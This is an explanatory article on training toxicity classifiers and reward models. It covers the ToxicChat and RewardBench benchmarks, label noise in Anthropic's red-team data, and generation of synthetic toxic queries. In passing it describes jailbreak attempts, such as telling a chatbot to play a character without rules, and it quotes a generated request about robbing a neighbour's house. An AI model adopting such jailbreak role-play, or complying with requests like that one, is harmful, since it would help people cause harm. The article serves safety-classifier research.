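# Synthetic safe and unsafe training data for toxicity classifiers and reward models: what it does to ToxicChat and RewardBench scores

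## Toxicity classifiers, reward models and the two benchmarks

A toxicity classifier takes a text and outputs the probability that it is toxic or harmful. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, which should be higher for answers that people prefer. Chatbot developers use reward models during training to judge which of the chatbot's answers are good, and toxicity classifiers to screen messages once it is running.

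Toxicity classifiers and reward models both learn from labelled examples. Researchers often take these from two collections published by the AI company Anthropic. The red-team subset holds transcripts of people trying to make a chatbot produce harmful output. In the helpfulness subset, people asked for ordinary help and marked the better of two answers. Increasingly, researchers also have a language model write more examples and add them to the training set, which is known as augmentation. They usually check whether the additions help by seeing how the trained model's score on a public test changes. Toxicity classifiers are often tested on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot queries labelled for toxicity. Reward models are often tested on RewardBench, a set of prompts with two answers each, one of which the reward model should score higher.

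### What each model outputs and how it learns

Many recent toxicity classifiers are language models. Those that screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs are called guard models. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how they are usually used. The guard model classifies the user's message, or the message together with the chatbot's answer, as safe or unsafe. If the result is "unsafe", the system rejects the message or withholds the answer. Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023) screens both inputs and outputs with one model.

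A language model has no ready-made output for the probability of harm, so developers have to derive one. At each step the model assigns a raw score, called a logit, to every word it could write next. Liu and colleagues take the logits z of the two words with which a guard model can answer, "safe" and "unsafe", and rescale them so that the two probabilities add up to one:

P(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe))

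The alternative is to replace the word-predicting layer with a small scoring layer used only for classification. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta.

The standard training objective for a classifier is cross-entropy. If the model gives a text probability p of being toxic, the loss is −log p when the text is labeled "toxic" and −log(1 − p) when it is labeled "harmless". A toxic text adds a loss of 0.11 if the model gives it 0.9, and 2.30 if the model gives it 0.1 (with natural logarithms, as throughout). Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all texts, each scored separately against its own label.

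Reward models learn from comparisons instead. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench*, set out the common recipe. People read a prompt with two answers and pick the better one, which gives a preference pair: one prompt, one answer marked chosen and one marked rejected. Developers then copy a language model, put in place of its final layer one that outputs a single number, and train it to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. What connects scores to preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If answers A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the model gives

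P(A preferred to B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)) = σ(s_A − s_B)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic, or sigmoid, function. The training loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the choice people actually made:

loss = −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected)

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. The chosen answer gives workable steps and scores 2.4, while the rejected one is vague and scores 1.4. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that people prefer the chosen answer is σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69; if they were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

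Two properties of this loss matter for generated data. First, the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so a score of 2.4 means nothing by itself, whereas a classifier's 0.9 is at least meant as a probability. Second, a pair has less effect on the weights as its gap grows. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has size 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5 for a tie, 0.27 at a gap of 1 and less than 0.02 at a gap of 4. If a generated pair's rejected answer is so bad that the model already scores it far below the chosen one, the pair therefore contributes almost nothing to training, and generating many more like it helps little.

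Once trained, the reward model stands in for human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an algorithm repeatedly samples answers from the chatbot, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Mistakes in the reward model can therefore carry over to the chatbot.

### ToxicChat

Most toxicity data before 2023 came from social media, where people post their views directly. Chatbot users mostly ask questions and give instructions, and a harmful request can be polite. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built the *ToxicChat* benchmark to cover this kind of text, and one of its examples is a courteous request for a ranking of races by IQ. They randomly sampled queries that people had typed into the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, between March 30 and April 12, 2023. They kept only the first message of each conversation,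 removed non-English messages and messages of fewer than three words, and masked personal information.

ToxicChat bases its definition of "toxic" on one of undesired content from a 2019 study of offensive language by Marcos Zampieri and colleagues. The paper counts offensiveness, sexism, hateful speech "and some other undesired content" as toxic, which leaves a good deal to the annotator's judgment. Each query receives a 0 or a 1. Four of the researchers did the labelling themselves because they did not want to show sensitive material to crowdworkers. All four first labelled a trial set of 720 queries. They agreed 96.11% of the time and found 7.22% of the queries toxic.

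During the trial they noticed users trying to trick the chatbot into toxic output with text that looks harmless, for instance by telling it to play a character without rules. They labeled these queries "jailbreaking" in addition to counting them as toxic.

More than nine in ten queries in the trial were harmless, so the team looked for a way to avoid reading all of them. They ran the queries through Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector, and labelled every query that scored below 10^(−1.43), or about 0.037, as non-toxic without human review. On the trial data, this rule would have missed one of the 48 toxic queries. In the first stage of collection, it labelled 4,668 of 7,599 queries, and people labelled the remaining 2,931. In a second stage, the team labelled 2,756 more by hand to enlarge the test set. After a final cleaning, 10,166 queries remained. Lin and colleagues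 reported in a blog post accompanying the dataset that 5,634 of these have human labels, so the other 4,532 have only automatic ones.

Lin and colleagues give two rules for settling the human labels. The first requires a strict majority, with at least three annotators in agreement. The second has two annotators see each query and the team discuss every conflict until it reached agreement. The first rule needs more than two annotators, so it presumably applies to the trial set and discussion settled the rest. The team also used GPT-4 to search the queries labelled non-toxic for toxic ones the annotators had missed. The paper reports an overall toxic share of 7.10% and a jailbreaking share of 1.75%, while the blog post reports 7.18% and 1.78%.

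Comparing ToxicChat scores requires knowing which queries were used. Lin and colleagues split the data at random into training and test halves of 5,083 queries each, but they compute their scores only on the human-labelled part of the test half. There are also at least two releases. *GradSafe* (2024), a method for detecting jailbreak prompts, uses the test set of ToxicChat-1123, while Liu and colleagues use a later release, toxicchat0124. Their test set has 2,853 queries, of which 2,491 are safe and 362 (12.7%) are unsafe. These are almost certainly the human-labelled test queries, because 2,853 is close to half of the 5,634 human-labelled queries and far from 5,083. *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025), another guard-model paper, gives the same count.

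Li and colleagues, whose experiment with generated queries is among the most detailed on this benchmark, also report 2,853 test queries but give the toxic share as 7.33%. If they used the same release, these figures are inconsistent, because 7.33% of 2,853 is 209 toxic queries, not 362. The complete dataset has a toxic share near 7% when the automatically labelled queries are included, so the percentage most likely describes the complete dataset and the count describes the human-labelled test part. The discrepancy matters because the toxic share determines the score a random classifier would get.

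Because the automatically labelled queries are left out, the test also does not count a classifier's false alarms on easy, harmless queries. These false alarms would matter in a running chatbot, where such queries make up most of the traffic. Lin and colleagues believe that the omission makes little or no difference to the assessment of a model. This is plausible for the share of toxic queries that a classifier finds, since hardly any toxic queries should be among those left out.

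Some of the ToxicChat labels are also open to dispute. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system that judges texts against written safety policies, audits ToxicChat labels that conflict with other verdicts. It traces many of the conflicts to borderline sexual and harassment cases, on which published policies differ, and to the pair of labels, which leaves unclear whether a jailbreak attempt that the chatbot refused should count as unsafe. It attributes the conflicts more to mismatched objectives and noisy real-world data than to careless annotators. A classifier trained under a different policy will therefore lose points on ToxicChat for some answers that are correct under that policy.

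### Precision, recall, F1 and AUPRC

Take 1,000 queries, of which 73 are toxic. A classifier flags 100 of them, and 50 of the flagged queries really are toxic. Its precision, the share of flagged queries that are toxic, is 50/100 = 0.50. Its recall, the share of toxic queries that it flags, is 50/73 = 0.68. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.58

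F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging every query (recall 1, precision 0.073, F1 0.14) or by flagging only the one query it scores as most likely to be toxic.

Accuracy is of little use here. The classifier in the example makes 73 errors (50 false alarms and 23 missed toxic queries), so its accuracy is 92.7%. A program that never flags anything also makes 73 errors and has the same accuracy. *ToxiFrench* (2025), a French toxicity dataset, similarly warns that accuracy figures from its full collection and its benchmark subset are not comparable, because less than 5% of the full collection is toxic, compared with 50% of the subset.

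A weakness of F1 is that it depends on the probability threshold chosen for flagging a query, such as 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. Two classifiers that rank queries equally well can have quite different F1 scores at the same threshold because one outputs higher probabilities. This would matter less if the probabilities were reliable, but Liu and colleagues found that guard models tend to be overconfident. On ToxicChat, the average gap between a prediction's confidence and its accuracy ranged from 8 to 21 percentage points across six models.

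The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids the need to choose a threshold. To compute it, one starts with a threshold so high that only the top-scoring query is flagged, lowers it step by step until every query is flagged, and plots precision against recall at each step. The area under this curve depends only on the order of the queries by score, and it is 1 if all toxic queries score above all harmless ones. Li and colleagues chose AUPRC for ToxicChat on the grounds that it needs no fixed threshold and suits data with an imbalance between toxic and harmless queries.

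A classifier that assigns random scores flags a random sample of queries at every threshold. In the example, 7.3% of the flagged queries will be toxic on average, so precision is about 0.073 at every level of recall, and the area under the precision-recall curve is also about 0.073. Chance-level AUPRC therefore equals the toxic share of the queries, apart from small-sample noise. For the 2,853 test queries, of which 362 are toxic, it is 0.127.

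The toxic share also affects the scores of classifiers that are better than chance. The classifier in the example flags 68% of toxic queries and 5.4% of harmless ones. If those rates stayed the same and the toxic share rose from 7.3% to 12.7%, its precision would rise from 0.50 to 0.65. AUPRC figures are comparable only between models tested on the same queries.

In the first tests on ToxicChat, by Lin and colleagues, some models had precision and recall that were far apart. OpenAI's moderation tool had a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7%, so it was usually right when it flagged a query but missed almost nine in ten toxic ones. HateBERT, a model further trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, had a recall of 77.3% but a precision of 6.3%. The researchers also trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, which reached an F1 of 42.7% with six older datasets combined and 72.1%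 with ToxicChat's own training half. One of the six older datasets, ToxiGen, consists of statements generated by the language model GPT-3. Training on ToxiGen alone gave an F1 of only 30.5%. The resulting model flagged 80% of the jailbreaking queries, but its precision was 20.4%, so about four in five of the queries it flagged were not toxic.

The gap between 42.7% and 72.1% is the practical reason to train a classifier on data that resemble the queries it will face. When no such data exist, generating examples is one way to try to supply them.

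### RewardBench

Before 2024, researchers usually tested reward models on held-out parts of older preference datasets, such as Anthropic's. Lambert and colleagues point out that accuracy on these datasets has a ceiling of 60 to 70%, because the original annotators disagreed with each other. A reward model that scores 68% might therefore be nearly perfect or mediocre. For their benchmark, they wanted pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that can be checked, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other answer. The research institute Ai2 released the benchmark in March 2024 with a launch post, *RewardBench* (2024).

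The result is a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, in four categories.

| Category | Pairs | What separates the chosen answer from the rejected one |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A good answer to an open-ended question against a clearly weaker one, mostly from a weaker model |
| Chat-Hard | 456 | Answers of similar quality, or a fluent rejected answer to a slightly different question |
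| Safety | 740 | Refusing dangerous requests, and answering harmless ones that merely sound alarming |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code against code with a bug (984 pairs), correct mathematics against a faulty solution (447) |

Lambert and colleagues took most of the prompts from existing test sets and paired the answers partly by automatic means. For some of the Chat pairs, for example, they matched an answer that GPT-4 had rated 10 with one it had rated 1. They checked the pairs by hand and threw out about 10% of the answers from that source, often because of factual errors. Reward models tend to favour long answers, so they also designed the set so that chosen answers are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter.

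On RewardBench, the reward model scores the chosen and rejected answers separately, and the pair counts as a win if the chosen answer scores higher. Accuracy is the share of wins, and random scores give 50%. A win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 10, although the two have very different Bradley-Terry losses, so training can lower the loss without changing the benchmark score.

The overall RewardBench score is the average of the category accuracies, not the share of all 2,985 pairs that a model gets right. Chat has a quarter as many pairs as Reasoning but the same weight, so a Chat pair counts about four times as much on average. Within Reasoning, mathematics and code have equal weight despite their different numbers of pairs. The original leaderboard also adds the older preference collections, called Prior Sets, as a fifth component at half weight. The best open model in the paper, ArmoRM,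 scored 96.9% on Chat, 76.8% on Chat-Hard, 92.2% on Safety and 97.3% on Reasoning. The mean of these four is 90.8%, but its official score was 89.0% because it scored 74.3% on the Prior Sets.

Lambert and colleagues list several weaknesses of RewardBench. The format of some pairs, especially in Reasoning, may reveal the right answer. In the mathematics pairs, the chosen solution is a reference answer and the rejected one comes from a language model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the style. Some reward models may also have trained on the test sets from which the prompts come. When the benchmark appeared, nobody had established that a reward model with a higher score produces a better chatbot after reinforcement learning. Later benchmarks examined this question, including *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a successor with new prompts.

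### Why researchers generate data, and what they generate

Toxic text is rare in most potential data sources. About 7% of ToxicChat's queries are toxic, so finding 1,000 toxic queries means going through some 14,000. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) found a much lower rate in conversations between software developers. A language model classed 805 of 124,757 conversations as toxic, and a manual review of suspicious cases then changed 155 labels to toxic and 14 to non-toxic, bringing the total to 946, or 0.76%. At that rate, finding 1,000 toxic conversations would mean going through about 132,000.

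The toxic messages in chat logs also tend to be sexual. In *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, at least one of two automatic detectors flagged 10.46% of user messages, and 88.51% of the user messages that OpenAI's detector flagged were sexual. The toxic messages gained by collecting more logs of this sort would mostly be sexual too, with few examples of other kinds, such as threats or requests for help with violence.

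Labelling is also expensive and unpleasant. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) judged it "prohibitively expensive" to mark every kind of toxicity in each prompt of a large training set. It ended up with one label on each of 88,762 training prompts, and ten experts fully labelled only the 15,063 validation and test prompts. *ToxiFrench* counts freedom from fatigue and emotional strain among the advantages that language models have over human annotators. Unless it refuses, a language model can write any number of harmful examples on any topic named in its instructions, and the instructions also supply the label because they specify what the text should be.

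Researchers use this in three ways, which are easy to mix up because two of them involve pairs.

- **Generated toxic texts** are single messages that go into a classifier's training set with the label "toxic", often next to harmless messages from another source. The label is only as good as the generator's obedience, and a toned-down request with a "toxic" label teaches the wrong lesson. There is also a subtler problem. If all the toxic examples are machine-written and all the harmless ones come from people, a classifier can reduce its cross-entropy loss by telling machine prose from human prose, which is no help on ToxicChat, where people wrote everything.

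- **Matched safe/unsafe pairs** are two messages that are alike except that one is harmful, such as a question about opening the lock on one's own suitcase and the same question about a neighbour's front door. Topic, length and style are nearly the same in both, so they offer the classifier no shortcut. The main purpose is to prevent over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests that contain alarming words. In training, the two messages usually enter the cross-entropy loss as separate texts with opposite labels.

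- **Generated preference pairs** consist of one prompt and two answers, and they train a reward model through the Bradley-Terry loss. Neither answer has to be harmful. The rejected one may simply be less accurate or less complete, and what counts as the better answer depends on the prompt: a refusal is the right choice for a request to build a bomb and the wrong one for a request to fix a bicycle. Shortcuts exist here as well. If the generator makes its good answers longer than its bad ones, the reward model can learn to favour length, and on RewardBench, where the chosen answers are no longer than the rejected ones, that habit will not help it and may cost it points.

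## Red-team and helpfulness data used as toxic and safe labels

Models can also learn shortcuts from training messages that people wrote. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, trained a toxicity classifier on Anthropic's red-team and helpfulness subsets and tested it on ToxicChat. They also trained a reward model on the helpfulness subset and tested it on RewardBench. Their results serve as a baseline for these data without generated examples, which Li and colleagues later added.

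### How Anthropic collected the two subsets

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the red-team collection. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Workers could pick one of a few topics listed in the instructions or choose their own, and were asked to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. At each turn the chatbot gave two answers, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted one to four turns.

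At the end of each conversation, workers rated from 0 to 4 how successful they had been at making the chatbot say something bad. By their own ratings, about 35% of the attempts succeeded. Three reviewers then rated a sample of 1,000 transcripts on the same scale, and agreement was low. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when ratings of 3 and 4 counted as success and lower ratings as failure. The attempts are less varied than their number suggests, because about 50 workers made some 80% of them and some workers saved time with templates, such as asking for an insulting term for one group after another.

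The helpfulness collection used a very similar interface. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had workers ask for help with any text-based task and pick the more helpful and honest of two answers at each turn. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, and two later rounds with improved chatbots added 52,000 and 22,000. They also report 44,000 red-team comparisons, almost all from the first round. A typical conversation contains about four comparisons, so there are far fewer conversations than comparisons. The red-team data exists both as whole transcripts with success ratings and as comparisons between two answers.

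### Labelling by source

Wu and colleagues describe the helpfulness conversations as driven by benign intent and the red-team conversations as leading to a toxic topic. They do not state a labelling rule, but this implies that all text from the red-team subset counts as toxic and all text from the helpfulness subset as safe. The label therefore depends on the worker's task, regardless of what the worker wrote.

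The paper names the two subsets but does not specify which files, how many examples or which conversation turns were used for training. In the training data fragments it prints, a request for help finding a boss's home appears five times in one list of ten, and a question about mending a fingernail with Crazy Glue appears four times in another list. This repetition is consistent with the comparison files, in which one conversation can yield several comparisons. Another fragment, "Yes, give me her home", reads like a reply in the middle of a conversation, so the training texts probably include more than opening messages.

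Some red-team messages are harmless but would still be labelled toxic. In a note to its regular workers, Anthropic suggested testing the chatbot's honesty with nonsense, such as asking why machine screws are important when cooking pasta. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited the comparison data and sorted the red-team prompts into ten clusters. Nine cover subjects such as theft, violence and drugs, while the tenth, called "irrelevant", includes a prompt asking whether time only flows forward. Anthropic's note also encouraged helpfulness workers to bring tasks that merely seem bad, such as making an angry email full of curse words friendly. Such examples usefully teach a classifier that curse words can be safe, but workers could also bring requests that really are harmful, and these would be labelled safe too.

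The success ratings do not help find the mislabelled messages, because they are based on the chatbot's answers. A request for bomb-making instructions that the chatbot refused would get a 0, while an innocent question that drew an insulting answer could get a 4.

A classifier can also get most of the labels right by recognising topic or style. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the two halves of the comparison data share only one topic, the worker and chatbot discussing their own conversation. Otherwise, the helpfulness half covers subjects like cooking, history and holidays, while the red-team half covers subjects like digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more frequent in the red-team half, so a classifier could learn to treat mentions of either group as a sign of toxicity.

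Bai and colleagues showed that a model can easily distinguish the two sources. They measured how far a prompt's internal representation lay from those of typical helpfulness prompts, without using any red-team data. For the best model, a random red-team prompt lay further away than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. When they added ten red-team prompts as examples, a model 4,000 times smaller than Anthropic's largest reached 86%. A model that small probably can't recognize harm well, so differences in vocabulary and subject may well be enough to separate the two sources.

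Suppose a training set holds 1,000 red-team messages, of which 150 are harmless, and 1,000 helpfulness messages, of which 20 are harmful. Labelling every red-team message toxic and every helpfulness message safe gets 170 of the 2,000 labels wrong. A classifier that judged harm perfectly would score 91.5% against these labels, while one that only recognised the source would score 100%. Cross-entropy training also favours recognising the source. If a harmless red-team question about pasta is labelled toxic, the loss is 3.0 when the classifier gives it a 0.05 probability of being toxic, and only 0.05 when the classifier gives it 0.95.

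Held-out data from the same collection cannot reveal whether a classifier has learned to detect an example's source instead of its toxicity. Wu and colleagues set aside 20% of the training examples to choose the best version of each classifier. If those examples were also labelled by source, choosing this way also favours versions that detect the source.

There is still a good case for labelling by source. It supplies tens of thousands of examples without hand labelling, whereas Lin and colleagues labelled several thousand ToxicChat queries by hand. Ganguli and colleagues intended their transcripts to be used for building harmfulness classifiers, among other things. Red-team messages are also harmful far more often than helpfulness messages, so the labels are right on average. In the invented example, 85% of the "toxic" labels are correct. If the wrong labels were spread at random, a classifier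 with enough data would still rank harmful messages above harmless ones, because the errors would only pull its probabilities towards the middle. Errors that correlate with a topic or style do not cancel out like this, and more data from the same source does not remove them.

### Finding and penalising unrelated features

Wu and colleagues try to identify what the classifier could be picking up and to restrain whatever has nothing to do with the task. Their classifier works on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents texts internally. They take these from the 16th of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open language model, and train a logistic regression on them:

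P(toxic) = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the embedding, and θ holds one weight for each number in it. Training is head-only, meaning it changes θ but not the language model.

A single number in an embedding has no clear meaning, because it helps to represent many different concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the embedding as a combination of a few features out of many, each ideally standing for one concept. Each feature is a direction w in the space of embeddings. Its activation, which measures how strongly it is present in a text, is

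a = max(0, x · w)

Multiplying each active direction by its activation and adding up the results gives a reconstruction x̂ of the embedding. The standard training loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖ + λ Σ a

The reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖ makes the features capture as much of the embedding as possible, while the sum of activations, weighted by λ, penalizes using many features at once. The version in this experiment has 65,536 features and enforces sparsity directly by using only the 20 most active ones in each reconstruction.

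Wu and colleagues first train the autoencoder on about 711,000 queries from public datasets. Many of its features never activate on a given task's texts, so they continue training on those texts, teaching the unused features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. For the toxicity task, this reduced the number of unused features from 29,498 to 12,185 and roughly halved the reconstruction error.

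To find out what a feature stands for, they collect the ten text fragments that activate it most. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini summarises what the fragments have in common, or answers that it cannot tell, and then checks the summary in a separate session. It also rates the feature's relevance to the task as "yes", "probably", "maybe" or "no". Features for requests to find someone's home and for planning a robbery are rated "yes". A feature for the word "According" is rated "no", as is the one behind the Crazy Glue fragments, which GPT-4o-mini summarises as repairing things. The paper is inconsistent about which features with a clear meaning count as unrelated to the task. The main text counts all those rated below "yes", while the appendix counts only those rated below "probably".

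The final step is to train the classifier without the unrelated features. Wu and colleagues remove them from each embedding, but this may not be enough, because the remaining features can carry the same information. They compare this to a job recommendation system whose developers delete the applicant's gender although the first name Alice still gives it away. They therefore add a penalty to the classifier's loss:

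loss = cross-entropy + β Σ |θ · w_j|

The sum runs over all unrelated features w_j. The product θ · w_j is far from zero if the classifier's weights point in the feature's direction or the opposite one, so the feature's presence would change the classifier's output. With β = 3, a product of 0.2 for the Crazy Glue feature adds 0.6 to the loss. Using the feature then reduces the total loss only if it lowers the cross-entropy by more than 0.6.

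The method doesn't change the labels, so a pasta question from the red-team subset still counts as toxic. It only makes such labels harder for the classifier to fit using features like cooking.

### Results on ToxicChat and RewardBench

The table gives average scores in percent over six random seeds. "Early stopping" is the version of the ordinary classifier that did best on the held-out training examples. Spectral regularisation makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input, regardless of what the changes mean.

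| Method | ToxicChat F1 | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Mistral to reason and then decide | 33.7 | 60.8 |
| Early stopping | 41.0 | 69.0 |
| General penalty on large weights | 42.7 | 69.2 |
| Spectral regularisation | 44.8 | 71.5 |
| Full method | 50.4 | 72.4 |
| Full method, autoencoder without task-specific training | 49.5 | 70.9 |
| Unrelated features removed but not penalised | 40.8 | 67.5 |

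The full method scored 9.4 F1 points higher than early stopping on ToxicChat. Removing the unrelated features without the penalty did not improve scores on either benchmark, so the improvement depends on the penalty.

Accuracy on ToxicChat rose from 66.6% with the ordinary classifier to 75.6% with the full method. If the test set has 362 toxic and 2,491 harmless queries, the ordinary classifier found about 331 of the toxic ones and wrongly flagged about 921 harmless ones. The full method found about 353 and wrongly flagged about 687. Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer false alarms, as one would expect if the ordinary classifier had been mistaking red-team topics or style for harm. Even the full method flags more than a quarter of the harmless queries, which is far too many for a running chatbot.

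Wu and colleagues give the toxic share as 7.33%, as Li and colleagues do, but given Wu and colleagues' own scores, this cannot be the share among the test queries. At that share, a classifier with an accuracy of 75.6% could reach an F1 of at most 37.5%, which is lower than the F1 they report.

The full method found more toxic queries and produced fewer false alarms, so it must rank the queries better. A different threshold cannot explain both improvements, because lowering the threshold finds more toxic queries but also produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

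It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from suppressing irrelevant features. The general penalty on large weights added only 1.7 points on ToxicChat, which suggests that the choice of features matters. But spectral regularisation, which also ignores meaning, achieved 3.8 of the 9.4 points gained on ToxicChat and 2.5 of the 3.4 gained on RewardBench. The experiment has no control that penalises an equal number of randomly chosen features. This matters because the autoencoder has many more features than the embedding has dimensions, so if most features count as unrelated, the penalty shrinks the weights in almost every direction and acts partly as general regularisation. The ordinary classifier probably relied on irrelevant features to some extent, but the 9.4-point gain does not measure how much.

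The ordinary classifier's score also supports the case for labelling by source. By the same calculation, the classifier found about 91% of the toxic queries, while Mistral found about 21% when asked to reason before deciding. The classifier's F1 is about the same as RoBERTa-base's when trained on six older datasets. Even the full method stays far below the 72.1% that RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model, reached when trained on ToxicChat's training half.

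The gain on RewardBench was smaller, at 3.4 points. It hardly depended on the penalty strength β, as accuracy stayed near its peak for values from 0.75 to 6. The reward model was trained on workers' choices between two helpfulness answers, so labelling by source did not affect this result. These choices are also noisy. In a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

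Leaving out the red-team comparisons can both help and harm a reward model. Chehbouni and colleagues judged 43.7% of the preferred answers they examined in these comparisons to be harmful, and workers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse. But Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons do much worse than chance on red-team comparisons, presumably because they favour the answer that complies. In some of RewardBench's Safety pairs, the better answer is a refusal, and such a model may get many of those pairs wrong. Wu and colleagues report only the overall accuracy, which could hide a low score on these pairs.

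## Two hundred generated queries and the ToxicChat score

Wu and colleagues left the training data unchanged and restricted what the classifier could learn from it. Li and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that method, instead use sparse-autoencoder features to extend the data. They look for harmful concepts that the training texts lack and have a language model write a query for each. In their main comparison, a classifier trained with about 200 generated toxic queries reaches an AUPRC of 62.60% on ToxicChat, compared with 49.59% for one trained on the full human-written dataset.

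### Finding the gaps and filling them

The method starts from a reference set of 8,637 examples, a tenth of the red-team and helpfulness data. Li and colleagues run each text through Llama 3.1 8B and pass the activations from a middle layer to a sparse autoencoder of the same size as Wu and colleagues'. The autoencoder gives every feature an activation at every position in the text, roughly once per word. For the text as a whole, they take the highest of these:

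g_i(x) = max_t Z_i(x, t)

Here Z_i(x, t) is the activation of feature i at position t of text x. The feature counts as active if g_i(x) is above a threshold δ, which is normally 0. One mention of heroin in a long message can be enough to make a feature count as active.

GPT-4o-mini then rates how well each feature indicates toxic intent, on the same four-step scale that Wu and colleagues used, but this time a "maybe" is enough for a feature to count as relevant. Two annotators checked a sample of the features GPT-4o-mini had selected. Both judged the feature relevant in 84% of cases and irrelevant in 5%, and in the remaining 11% they disagreed or could not tell. The sample included no rejected features, so the check does not measure how many relevant ones GPT-4o-mini missed.

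Of the relevant features that are active in the reference set, 214 are missing from the seed data, the texts available before the new ones are added. The procedure for each missing feature has four steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B receives a description of the feature and writes a few candidate texts.
2. The autoencoder scores the candidates. The one with the highest activation and the one with the lowest become a demonstration pair.
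3. Llama 3.1 8B receives the pair in a new prompt and writes more texts.
4. The researchers discard texts that do not activate the feature, rank the rest by activation and keep the best.

This leaves 200 texts. For instance, one feature responds to questions about whom or what to rob, and the query written for it is about what to steal from a rich neighbour's house.

The demonstration pairs that Li and colleagues call "contrastive" each contain a strong and a weak expression of the same feature, rather than an unsafe text and a safe one. Both texts come from a prompt about a harmful concept, so the weak one may be harmful too, or merely off topic. The pair only shows the generator what to produce, and nothing in the procedure creates a harmless counterpart to the robbery question.

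The generation prompt specifies an "overtly toxic" user query of 5 to 60 words, with slang, hesitations and small mistakes to make it sound like a real user's. Every query automatically gets the label "toxic". The filter in step 4 checks that the query activates the feature, but this doesn't guarantee that the query is harmful. For example, "Why do people rob banks?" might well activate a robbery feature.

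A classifier also needs safe examples, which the paper describes in much less detail. Li and colleagues report about 200 toxic training examples but don't give the number of safe ones. They label helpfulness queries as safe, so the safe examples are presumably messages that people wrote for the helpfulness subset. If so, all the toxic examples are machine-written and all the safe ones are human-written, and the classifier may learn to recognise machine-written text instead of harm. The same would apply to the rival generation methods in the comparison if the researchers combined those methods' texts with the same safe examples.

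### Coverage and the error bound

Li and colleagues measure how well a generated dataset covers the relevant concepts with a ratio they call Feature Activation Coverage:

coverage = |F_gen| / |F_ref|

F_ref is the set of relevant features that at least one reference text activates, and F_gen is the set of those that at least one generated text activates. If the reference texts activate four relevant features (robbery, heroin, stalking and forgery) and the generated texts activate the first three, coverage is 75%, and adding a hundred more robbery questions would not change it.

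The 200 generated texts have a coverage of 81.78%. This is evidently 175 of 214 missing features, since all the coverage figures for this task are multiples of 1/214. Coverage is lower than the filter would suggest. If each of the 200 texts activated a different target feature, coverage would be at least 93%, so some texts must share a target or fail to activate it. Many activations are also weak. The texts cover 98 features at a threshold of 1 and 87 at a threshold of 2. Texts generated without demonstration pairs cover 149, 88 and 68 features at thresholds of 0, 1 and 2, so the pairs help.

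The theoretical argument for the method is an upper bound on an error. Let D be the distribution of texts that the classifier will face and D_gen the distribution of generated texts. The error is the difference between the classifier's expected loss on D and its average loss on the generated texts it trained on. If no text can have a loss above C, then

error ≤ 2C · TV(D, D_gen) + sampling error

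TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common. The sampling error arises because the classifier trains on a limited number of texts from D_gen.

The next step splits the distance between the distributions into a part that the features capture and a part that they don't:

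TV(D, D_gen) ≤ √( ½ · (KL_features + ε) )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is large when something common under p is rare under q. KL_features compares the distributions of feature activations in real and generated texts. The remaining term, ε, is the average divergence between real and generated texts that have the same feature activations. The reason to look for missing features is that filling them in should reduce KL_features, since fewer patterns in the real texts would then be absent from the generated ones.

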